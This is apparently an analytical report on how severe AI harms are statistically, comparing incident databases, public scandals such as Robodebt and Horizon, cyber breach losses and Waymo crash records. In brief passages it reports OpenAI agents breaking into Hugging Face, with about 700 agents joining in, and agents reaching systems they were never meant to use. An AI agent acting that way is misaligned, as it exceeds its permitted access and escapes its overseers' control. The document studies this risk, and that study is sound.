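According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident enters a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, keeps a record and passes it on, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims are the most likely to enter a database.

If journalists prefer large harms, the tail will look too heavy. Suppose that the true tail exponent is *a* and that the chance of a report rises with the size of the harm, *x*, to the power *b*. The density of reported harms is then proportional to

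$$x^{-(a+1)} \times x^{b} = x^{-(a-b+1)}$$

so the reported harms have a tail exponent of *a* − *b*. If each doubling of harm made a report 41 percent more likely, *b* would be 0.5, and a true exponent of 1.8 would appear as 1.3. The distortion stops once harms are so large that journalists report all of them. An analyst could therefore set a high threshold, but that would leave very few incidents, whereas the fit for IT overruns used 495 projects.

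Journalists also like novelty, which has a less predictable effect. A chatbot's shocking answer can make headlines around the world without hurting anyone, and the hundredth crash of a certain kind may get less attention than the first.

By contrast, the recorded tail may be too thin because slow, widespread harms go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having reported it. The total harm could be very large. The tracker also leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates individual incidents.

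Companies rarely fill these gaps themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that file reports with the US securities regulator had reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents studied that involved them. Failures that damage only the company's own business, the kind most similar to IT overruns, are probably even more likely to stay private. Large losses are harder to hide than small ones, so this too may make the typical recorded incident look worse than the typical incident overall.

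Much of what is recorded is deliberate misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that about half of the incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and it classifies about half of all incidents as intentional. Of the 1,498 incidents in the June export, 567 fell under malicious actors and 314 under safety failures and limitations of AI systems. A tail exponent for the whole database would therefore largely describe fraud and deepfakes. Fitting the system failures separately would give a better comparison with IT projects that went wrong by accident, though they make up only about a fifth of the data.

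The record also leaves out catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose a disaster that would harm a million people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Ten years of perfect records would have a 90 percent chance of not including it, even though its expected harm is 10,000 victims a year. The AI Incident Database does accept near misses, but how much harm they could have caused is a matter of opinion.

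### Fewer incidents per use

Incident databases are better for tracking how often incidents happen than how severe they are. Trout and colleagues compared incidents with usage for the most advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. They measured usage by combining the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with companies' spending.

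Incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and usage by about 350 percent, so incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80 percent over the two years. To check this, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time. The ratio fell in every case except the one where only the two companies' own reports remained in the incident index.

They caution that three yearly figures are too few for firm conclusions. The companies' reports include blocked attempts at misuse, so they partly measure how hard the companies were looking. News outlets may also have reported a smaller share of incidents as AI became routine, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold,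 so the ratio fell by about 12 percent.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million relevant US conversations in 2024 (60 percent) and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025 (33 percent), so the number of bad responses rose by two thirds while their share fell. They combined OpenAI's published percentages with figures on ChatGPT's users, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US, rather than counting incidents. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

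A falling rate is compatible with any trend in severity, because

$$\text{harm per use} = \text{incidents per use} \times \text{average harm per incident}$$

If incidents per use fall by 80 percent while the average incident becomes five times as harmful, the average harm per use stays the same. If harm is heavy-tailed, the average depends on rare disasters that a three-year record may not contain. Trout and colleagues note that their ratio does not describe the distribution of losses.

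An increase in the number of serious incidents would not prove that the tail is getting heavier, either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high ratings for several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. If the total number of incidents grew at the same rate, the share with such ratings stayed the same.

The worst incident on record should get worse as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution of severity doesn't change. Trout and colleagues' index contains about 3.8 times as many incidents for 2025 as for 2023. If severity followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.3 in both years, the typical worst incident of the year would have become about 2.8 times as severe (3.8 to the power 1/1.3).

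## Individual cases, from small claims to national scandals

The incident databases seldom record how much harm an incident did, but official documents sometimes do. For each case below, the amount comes from a court, a public inquiry, a regulator, a company filing or a government's accounts of what it paid the victims. This excludes private settlements and journalists' estimates, and it favours harms that can be measured in money.

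The cases involve three kinds of system. A learned system, such as a chatbot, is one that developers fit to data. A fixed rule is a formula that a person writes and a computer applies automatically. Ordinary software, such as an accounting program, makes no judgement about anyone.

| Case | Kind of system | Documented amount | Roughly, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot, Canada | learned | C$812 award | 600 |
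| Invented citations, US | learned | $5,000 sanction | 5,000 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | fixed rule | $20 million settlement | 20 million |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, US | learned | at least $110 million, alleged and not decided | 110 million |
| Knight Capital, US | ordinary software | loss of more than $460 million | 460 million |
| Robodebt, Australia | fixed rule | A$1.41 billion in refunds and settlements | 1 billion |
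| Horizon, UK | ordinary software | £1.67 billion in redress so far | 2.2 billion |
| Childcare benefits affair, Netherlands | learned model and officials' decisions | €11.6 billion expected | 13 billion |

The smallest amount comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google, alleging that an AI-written search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company.

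Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people between 2013 and 2015. Knight Capital, a trading firm, incurred its losses in about 45 minutes in 2012. The US securities regulator later found that a faulty software update had sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market.

These amounts measure different things. The sanction punished the lawyers and does not measure the losses their mistake caused. Knight Capital bore its own loss, as an organization does with a cost overrun, while the public systems mostly harmed people who had no say in them.

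The three largest amounts come from systems that were in use years before ChatGPT. This agrees with *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which reviewed more than 200 incidents and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used a method called income averaging, described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the period and compared the result with what that person had reported each fortnight. If the averaged income was higher, the recipient had to explain why. The government raised a debt against anyone who did not.

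Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Income averaging would therefore wrongly show A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed about A$4,100 from each person in the first group and collected just under A$2,000 from each person in the second. These individual sums were modest for a government but not for people on benefits, and the total was huge because the government applied one formula to everyone.

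The same false debt could also do very different amounts of harm. Under the new settlement, most claimants can choose either a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 or an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

Government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the later chances to stop:

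- In 2015, officials tested the process on 2,600 people. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, but a brief on the results never went to the head of the department.
- In early 2017, after a wave of public criticism, two departments deceived the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.
- In 2018, a law firm sent draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Officials paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.
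- In March 2019, the head of the department persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a report.

The government stopped averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had given an opinion on the practice. The Royal Commission concluded that stopping had never been an option because of the focus on savings. In the growth model discussed earlier, harm ends when somebody discovers the fault. Robodebt's fault was discovered before the launch, and the size of the harm depended on how long officials took to act.

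### Horizon

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software could make a branch appear to be missing money. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, were liable for shortfalls under their contracts, so the Post Office demanded the money from them. Many paid with their savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

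A bug in accounting software usually takes an afternoon to correct, but here the contract made subpostmasters personally liable for each false shortfall. Because thousands of branches used the same system under similar terms, the errors affected subpostmasters all over the country.

Each subpostmaster could see only one branch's accounts, and many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. The High Court did not rule until December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

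The cost is still rising. By February 2025, claimants had received about £768 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 28 February 2025* (2025). *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts the total seventeen months later at £1,666 million, more than double, for over 13,300 claimants, or about £125,000 each. Lawyers' fees for running the schemes add another £126.1 million, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The largest scheme closed to new applications in January 2026, but Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* notes that claims received before then are still in progress.

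The figure for Horizon's severity has more than doubled since early 2025. Recent AI incidents are at a much earlier stage than Horizon, so comparing their known costs with those of older scandals may understate how severe they turn out to be.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with high scores. The harshest part was a legal interpretation that could require parents to repay the whole year's benefit if they could not document a small part of their costs.

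By the end of 2025 the authorities had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery programme, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from the lower house. The government expects the programme to cost at most €11.6 billion in total, or about €265,000 per recognised victim. The affair has about a tenth as many victims as Robodebt but will cost more than ten times as much.

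Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent by the end of 2025 was basic compensation to parents. The programme also pays off debts, supports families in other ways and processes claims. It has struggled with the claims, missing 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that judges set for its decisions. About a third of the recognised victims had failed a quick first check and were accepted only after a full assessment.

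The payments are a poor measure of how losses varied between families, because about 60 percent of victims received exactly €30,000, the minimum, whether their loss was close to that or far below it. Nearly 1,900 victims received more than €90,000. Families that used every scheme except the one for additional damages received an average of about €117,500 each, according to another Tweede Kamer document.

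### Redress compared with the forecast

The closest equivalent to an IT project's cost ratio for a harmful public system is the cost of redress divided by the savings or budget its sponsors forecast. Robodebt has several possible figures for both the redress cost and the forecast.

The Royal Commission, which Beach quotes, reported that the government expected the 2015 package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The news agency AAP gives a savings forecast of A$4.7 billion for the scheme, a figure that probably includes later expansions. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement and up to A$548.5 million in the second, for a total of up to A$660.5 million. Adding the A$751 million that it collected and had to return brings the total to as much as A$1.41 billion.

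The New Daily (2026) reports a larger total of more than A$2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the full A$1.763 billion in false debts. If the total was calculated that way, it includes about A$1 billion that the government was never owed and never collected.

| Cost of redress | Divided by A$1.7 billion | Divided by A$4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements, A$660.5 million | 0.39 | 0.14 |
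| Settlements and refunds, A$1.41 billion | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Reported total, A$2.4 billion | 1.41 | 0.51 |

The highest ratio is ten times the lowest, but it would still be unremarkable among IT projects, about a tenth of which cost more than double their budgets. Yet Robodebt was one of the worst failures in Australian public administration. The ratio doesn't reflect this because a scheme that reaches more people has both more victims and a larger savings forecast, so its reach has little effect on the ratio.

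The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Robodebt had saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind back, according to figures the prime minister quoted at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The savings were less than a tenth of the larger forecast, and the costs do not include the 2026 settlement. The commission wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings.

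Horizon is directly linked to the IT records because it grew out of the British benefits project that Budzier and Flyvbjerg used as an example of a costly failure. After the Benefits Agency withdrew in 1999, the Post Office kept the part that automated its branches. The original contract was worth about a billion pounds, so redress of £1.67 billion is about 1.7 times its value, or about 0.8 times in constant prices, since UK prices have roughly doubled since 1996. The project's forecast overrun of 30 percent did not indicate the harm that the surviving software would do to its users.

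### What counts as caused by AI

Hoffmann counts a harm as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. Hoffmann distinguishes three ways in which AI can cause harm unintentionally: the system makes an error, people fail to oversee it properly, or it works as intended but does harm in the setting where it is used. Real cases often have several causes, and more than one of these can apply at once.

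ChatGPT invented the citations, and the lawyers failed to check its answers. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but the harm came from using the result as proof of a debt. The class action alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum and assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Robodebt's documents became public only because of a Royal Commission, and few incidents lead to one.

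The Dutch affair is the hardest to classify. If the model selected a family for review and officials then applied the law harshly, the model was part of the cause. But officials also found families in other ways and applied the same harsh rule to them. The recovery programme compensates parents for how the tax authority treated them, however it found them, so the €11.6 billion does not measure the harm the model caused.

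The size of the worst case therefore depends on how AI harm is defined. If the definition covers only court-confirmed harm from learned systems, the largest amount in the table is $5,000. If it covers every case in which a learned model played some part, the largest is about $13 billion.

The same uncertainty affects deaths. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late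 November. Until it does, an analyst has to count either all of these deaths as AI harms or none of them.

The usual formula for a tail exponent also assumes that incidents are independent, which some are not. The false debts that Robodebt raised against about 433,000 people all came from one decision to use averaging. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined in, so their actions were not 700 independent failures.

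### What the range of amounts can show

The Dutch affair will cost more than 20 million times as much as the Air Canada award, partly because harm depends on where people use a system as well as on the system itself. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow.

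A range this wide is good evidence against a thin tail, if the largest and smallest cases belong to the same population. If harm followed an exponential distribution, the largest of a million incidents would be only about 14 times the average. If that largest incident cost $13 billion, the average would be about $900 million, and only about one incident in 1.5 million would cost $600 or less. Small chatbot errors are surely far more common than that.

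The range cannot show how heavy the tail is, because that depends on how many small incidents there were for each large one. Suppose that the smallest incident costs $600, the largest costs $13 billion and harm follows a power law. The typical largest value among *n* incidents is about *n* to the power 1/*a* times the smallest, so

$$a \approx \frac{\ln n}{\ln(13\text{ billion}/600)} \approx \frac{\ln n}{16.9}$$

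If there are a million incidents, the tail exponent is about 0.82 and the mean is infinite, but if there are 100 million, the exponent is about 1.09 and the mean is finite. Nobody knows which count is closer to the truth. A lognormal distribution could also produce the same range. With a median of $600 and σ of about 3.5, the largest of a million incidents would typically cost around $13 billion, but the mean would still be finite.

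Fitting an exponent to the table would be even worse. With the undecided claim against Google left out and the Air Canada award as the threshold, the standard formula gives an exponent of about 0.08. Adding 100 more $5,000 sanctions to the table would raise it to about 0.37, even though the actual harms would be the same. The exponent depends on which cases somebody chose to include, and large scandals are the easiest to find.

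Trout and colleagues write that the worst incidents involving the most advanced AI seem to be getting more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. The apparent trend is worrying, but these, too, are selected cases, and the claims in a lawsuit are allegations until a court rules on them.

An insurer estimating a tail exponent would want the final amount of every settled claim, including the small ones. Xu and colleagues note that no such record exists yet for AI agents.

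## Loss records from cyber incidents and driverless cars

Researchers have better records for cyber incidents and driverless cars than for AI agents, for which nobody has a full set of settled claims. They have catalogued cyber incidents since about 2000, and developers of driverless cars must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. The two risks differ greatly in how widely one failure can cause harm, since a single break-in can expose a hundred million people's data, while a car can only hit what is near it. AI harm could resemble either, depending on how people use the system.

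### How many records one breach exposes

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents in which organisations, mostly in the US, lost people's personal data. The sizes of incidents with more than about 70,000 stolen identities followed a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. Companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions all had similar distributions.

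Maillart and Sornette traced the exponent to the sizes of the organisations. The largest losses grew with the number of employees, *S*, roughly as *S* to the power 1.3. Organisation sizes themselves follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1. A loss above *V* therefore requires an organisation larger than about *V* to the power 1/1.3, and the chance of that is

$$P(\text{loss} > V) \propto \left(V^{1/1.3}\right)^{-1} = V^{-0.77}$$

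This is within the margin of error of the measured 0.7. The explanation requires only that some organisations hold far more data than others and that thieves can take a million records about as easily as a thousand. Unlike the explanation Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed for IT overruns, it doesn't involve a chain reaction.

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) fitted a distribution to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. The tail was even heavier, and its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. But they found evidence of a maximum breach size, then about 200 million records, which makes the mean finite. They expected the maximum to grow by half over the next five years.

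In the simplest model that Wheatley and colleagues fitted, with an exponent of 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records, the average large breach exposes 3.1 million records. A breach many times larger than that maximum had already happened. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) mentions the 2013 theft of data from nearly 3 billion Yahoo accounts, the full extent of which became public only in 2017. Raising the model's maximum to 3 billion increases the average to about 15 million. A maximum estimated from past losses can therefore be far too low if the largest loss has not yet been disclosed.

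Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, preferred a different formula, the lognormal. They fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US breaches, and only the lognormal passed their test (p = 0.21). However, they fitted breaches of all sizes, while the other two teams fitted only large ones. With their parameters for malicious breaches, the lognormal falls as steeply at a million records as a power law with a tail exponent of 0.54. The equivalent exponent is 0.75 at ten million records and 0.96 at a hundred million. They accept that the power-law tail in the earlier study is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal.

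Unlike the power law, their lognormal has a finite mean, although for malicious breaches it is more than 200 times the median.

Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the size or number of data breaches over ten years, although security companies were reporting alarming increases. Figures from one company's report, after a correction to its largest case, implied that the number of exposed records had risen 282 percent in a year. In simulations where the underlying risk stayed constant, totals rose that much in 17.6 percent of year-to-year comparisons. A jump in the yearly total of AI harm would be equally weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

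### What the breaches cost

Financial losses from cyber incidents are harder to track than the number of records breached. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) uses costs from a database of companies' operational losses. It models losses above a high threshold separately to distinguish "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks".

Eling and colleagues later compared three databases. Advisen and SAS list financial losses, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC) counts only breached records. Malicious incidents involve an attacker, unlike negligent ones such as system errors and accidental disclosures.

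| Incidents | Measure | Number in the tail | Tail exponent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, Advisen | money | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Malicious, SAS | money | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Negligent, Advisen | money | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Negligent, SAS | money | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| Malicious, Advisen | accounts affected | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Negligent, Advisen | accounts affected | 27 | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 |
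| Malicious, PRC | records | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Negligent, PRC | records | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

Three of the four ranges for financial losses include 1, so the mean loss could be finite or infinite. The ranges also overlap the estimates for IT cost overruns, though that may be a coincidence.

Negligent incidents are the better comparison for AI systems that fail by accident. In the Advisen database, their financial losses have a heavier tail than those from malicious incidents, but in the SAS database the tail is lighter. With 34 and 43 incidents in the tails, either result could be due to chance.

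These records have some of the same gaps as AI incident databases. Advisen gives a financial loss for only about one incident in twenty. On average, 182 days passed before anyone noticed an incident, and another 836 before it entered the database. Still, Eling and colleagues could test for selective reporting in a way not yet possible for AI. Laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches took effect at different times in different US states. If organisations had previously disclosed only certain kinds of breach, the recorded incidents should have changed when the laws took effect, but in most of the tests they did not.

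### Why money has a thinner tail than records

In the table, counts of records and accounts mostly have heavier tails than monetary losses do. One reason is that larger breaches cost less per record. Edwards and colleagues cite a cost model by Jacobs in which the cost of a breach rises with the number of records to the power 0.76. In this model, the cost per record falls from about $410 for a breach of 1,000 records to about $44 for a breach of ten million.

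This changes the tail exponent in a predictable way. If *N* is the number of records, with tail exponent *a*, and the cost is *k* times *N* to the power 0.76, then

$$P(\text{cost} > c) = P\left(N > (c/k)^{1/0.76}\right) \propto c^{-a/0.76}$$

An exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for money, close to the two estimates for malicious incidents. An exponent of 0.82 becomes 1.08, in which case the mean number of exposed accounts would be infinite but the mean cost would be finite.

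The same could happen with AI. A chatbot's error may reach ten million people but delay most of them by only a few seconds, so the number of people reached would have a heavier tail than the harm. The financial cost could also rise faster than the number of people affected, for example if courts or hospitals could no longer cope, and then the cost would have the heavier tail.

### One faulty update, millions of machines

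A data breach usually affects one organisation, but in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands at once by sending a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

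Estimates of the loss vary widely. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, use a figure of $1.7 billion for the whole economy. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. Even the lower total comes to only about $200 per machine, so it is large only because there were so many machines. Losses from recent outages are also hard to estimate. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported a range of $100 million to $700 million for insurance losses from a Microsoft outage.

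Henderson and colleagues looked for more events of this kind in cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to identify claims that shared a cause, and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Insurance payouts are a poor measure of the damage because deductibles exclude small losses and policy limits cap large ones. The researchers therefore measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year.

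The number of victims fitted a power law with a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail exponent of 0.74 (p = 0.524), so events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better, but not significantly. These victim counts are the closest available measurement of how many organisations one shared fault affects, and they support the idea that correlated failures vary widely in size.

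The study is less convincing about the cost of future disasters. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a $200 billion event, a hundred times the size of the largest in their data, should happen about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They also assume that cost is proportional to the number of victims, although CrowdStrike had the highest reported cost and ranked only third by victims. They add that the forecast may be too pessimistic because people react. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies not yet hit switched off their computers.

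Cloud services can fail in the same way. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, distinguish isolated interruptions, where each customer's outage has its own length, from a systemic one, where every customer of a provider is offline for the same time *T*. Leaving out backups and recovery time, the total loss in a systemic outage is

$$\text{total loss} = T \times \sum_i w_i\, r_i\, c_i$$

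where *r* is a customer's annual revenue, *w* the share of its cloud-dependent business that relies on the failed provider, and *c* the fraction of annual revenue lost per day. A common rule of thumb sets *c* at 1/365. A thousand fully dependent firms with annual revenue of $36.5 million each would then lose $100 million a day between them.

Long and short interruptions average out across customers when outages are isolated, but not in a systemic outage, where everyone's loss is multiplied by the same outage length, *T*. If the customers stay the same, the total loss has the same kind of tail as *T*. Spreading customers across five equal providers would cut the loss from one failure to a fifth, but only if the providers do not depend on one another. Backups can also share a weakness with the original data. When a data centre of the French company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers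 also lost their backups, which were in the same building.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are controlled by learned systems on public roads, and their exposure is easy to measure in miles. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185.

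The company has an interest in these results, but other evidence is consistent with them. A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, it found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Insurance claims do not depend on how a company classifies its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

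Reports to the US regulator cover every company, but do not by themselves give a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore uses them to compare only the mix of crash types. Building a rate from separate sources is hard. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a figure of 1.67 incidents per million miles, but the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

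Most of these results concern frequency, but Waymo's two main figures can also be used to compare severity. If its cars have 18 percent of the expected injury crashes and 5 percent of the expected serious ones, their injury crashes are serious less than a third as often as those of human drivers. That suggests a thinner tail, at least up to the level of serious injuries.

Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to measure how often the most severe crashes happen. US drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving over Waymo's total distance would have led to about three deaths. That is too few to learn much about crashes that kill ten people. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

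### How bad one crash can be

The best argument for a thin tail is that a car's weight and speed limit the damage it can do. A crash can injure the people in the car, the people in whatever it hits and those standing nearby, but it usually stops the car. A crash is also obvious at once, so the harm does not keep growing unnoticed.

Suppose a thousand crashes injure 1,500 people in total and the worst possible crash, with a full bus, injures 50. No single crash could then account for more than about 3.3 percent of all injuries. For data breaches with a tail exponent of 0.7, Wheatley and colleagues give a formula under which the largest breach should account for about 30 percent of all stolen records, however many breaches there are.

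When losses are bounded in this way, past averages help predict future losses. An insurer that has seen a few thousand crashes knows roughly what the next thousand will cost, if the cars, roads and software stay much the same. Among deployed AI systems, robotaxis are probably the best candidate for thin-tailed losses.

### One fault in 4,488 cars

But the bound applies to a single crash, and robotaxis share their software. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. All the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

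The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also issued two recalls, one for the closed lanes and the other because cars did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

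The recalls are good evidence of a shared fault but not of a heavy tail. Every car had the closed-lane fault, yet Waymo reported eleven incidents and no collisions or injuries. The fault matters only when a car encounters a closed lane, which happens to different cars at different times. Under those conditions, a shared fault makes crashes more frequent without making any one crash worse. Waymo can also respond after the first few incidents, as it did here by stopping freeway driving across the whole fleet.

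That protection disappears if something triggers the fault everywhere at once. A bad update could do this, as CrowdStrike's did, and so could an attacker who controls the update system. The worst case then grows with the size of the fleet, although the worst single crash stays the same. If 1 percent of 4,488 cars crashed at once and each crash hurt two people, about 90 people would be hurt. In a fleet of a million cars, the same fault would hurt 20,000.

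A robotaxi fleet can also do harm without crashing, by stopping. When Waymo withdrew its freeway trips, passengers could take another route or another taxi. But in a city where most people relied on robotaxis, a sudden stoppage could strand hospital staff and block ambulances. The harm would depend on how long the cars stood still and how few alternatives people had, so it would resemble a cloud outage more than a car accident.

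### Which comparison fits general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model shares several features with the software behind large cyber losses. Many companies rely on the same few models, and anyone can copy a successful attack with almost no effort. Attackers also look for the weakest point, so the failures they cause are not a random sample of possible failures. Years of safe operation may provide little information about a flaw that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

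But the comparison with data theft has limits. A thief can copy every record in a database at once, whereas a faulty model usually does harm one answer or action at a time. Its answers also vary with the question, so a flaw in every copy may rarely cause harm, as with the closed-lane fault. And a wrong medical answer can injure someone directly, while a stolen record only creates an opportunity for harm.

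Many uses of AI are closer to driving, because each use is fairly separate and something outside the model limits the damage. An AI tutor's mistake affects one pupil, and a warehouse robot can hurt only the people within its reach.

But cars are unusually easy to study. Their task is narrow, and a mile is a reasonable unit of exposure, unlike a chatbot message, which may be about a recipe or the dose of a drug. Crashes are also visible, and the law requires companies to report them. The low crash rates show what one company achieved on one well-measured task, so they don't guarantee similar safety in a system that people can use for almost anything.

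Neither comparison covers an agent that can expand the range of things it can affect. A driverless taxi can't do this, but an agent with internet access may get into systems that its developers never meant it to use, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Both comparisons are also of little use for judging gradual effects on what people believe, which no crash report or insurance claim would record.

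The tail of harms therefore probably depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. Harms from the same model could have a thin tail when it is used as a reading tutor and a heavy one when it is used as a coding agent that can send updates to a million computers. The tail depends on how many people one action can reach and whether the same fault can affect many users at once.

Pooling these uses would hide the difference. Suppose 99 percent of incidents come from uses in which no incident can harm more than 50 people. In the other 1 percent, the number harmed follows a power law that starts at one person and has a tail exponent of 0.74, borrowed from the insurance claims. The share of all incidents that harm more than 50 people is then

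$$0.01 \times 50^{-0.74} \approx 0.00055$$

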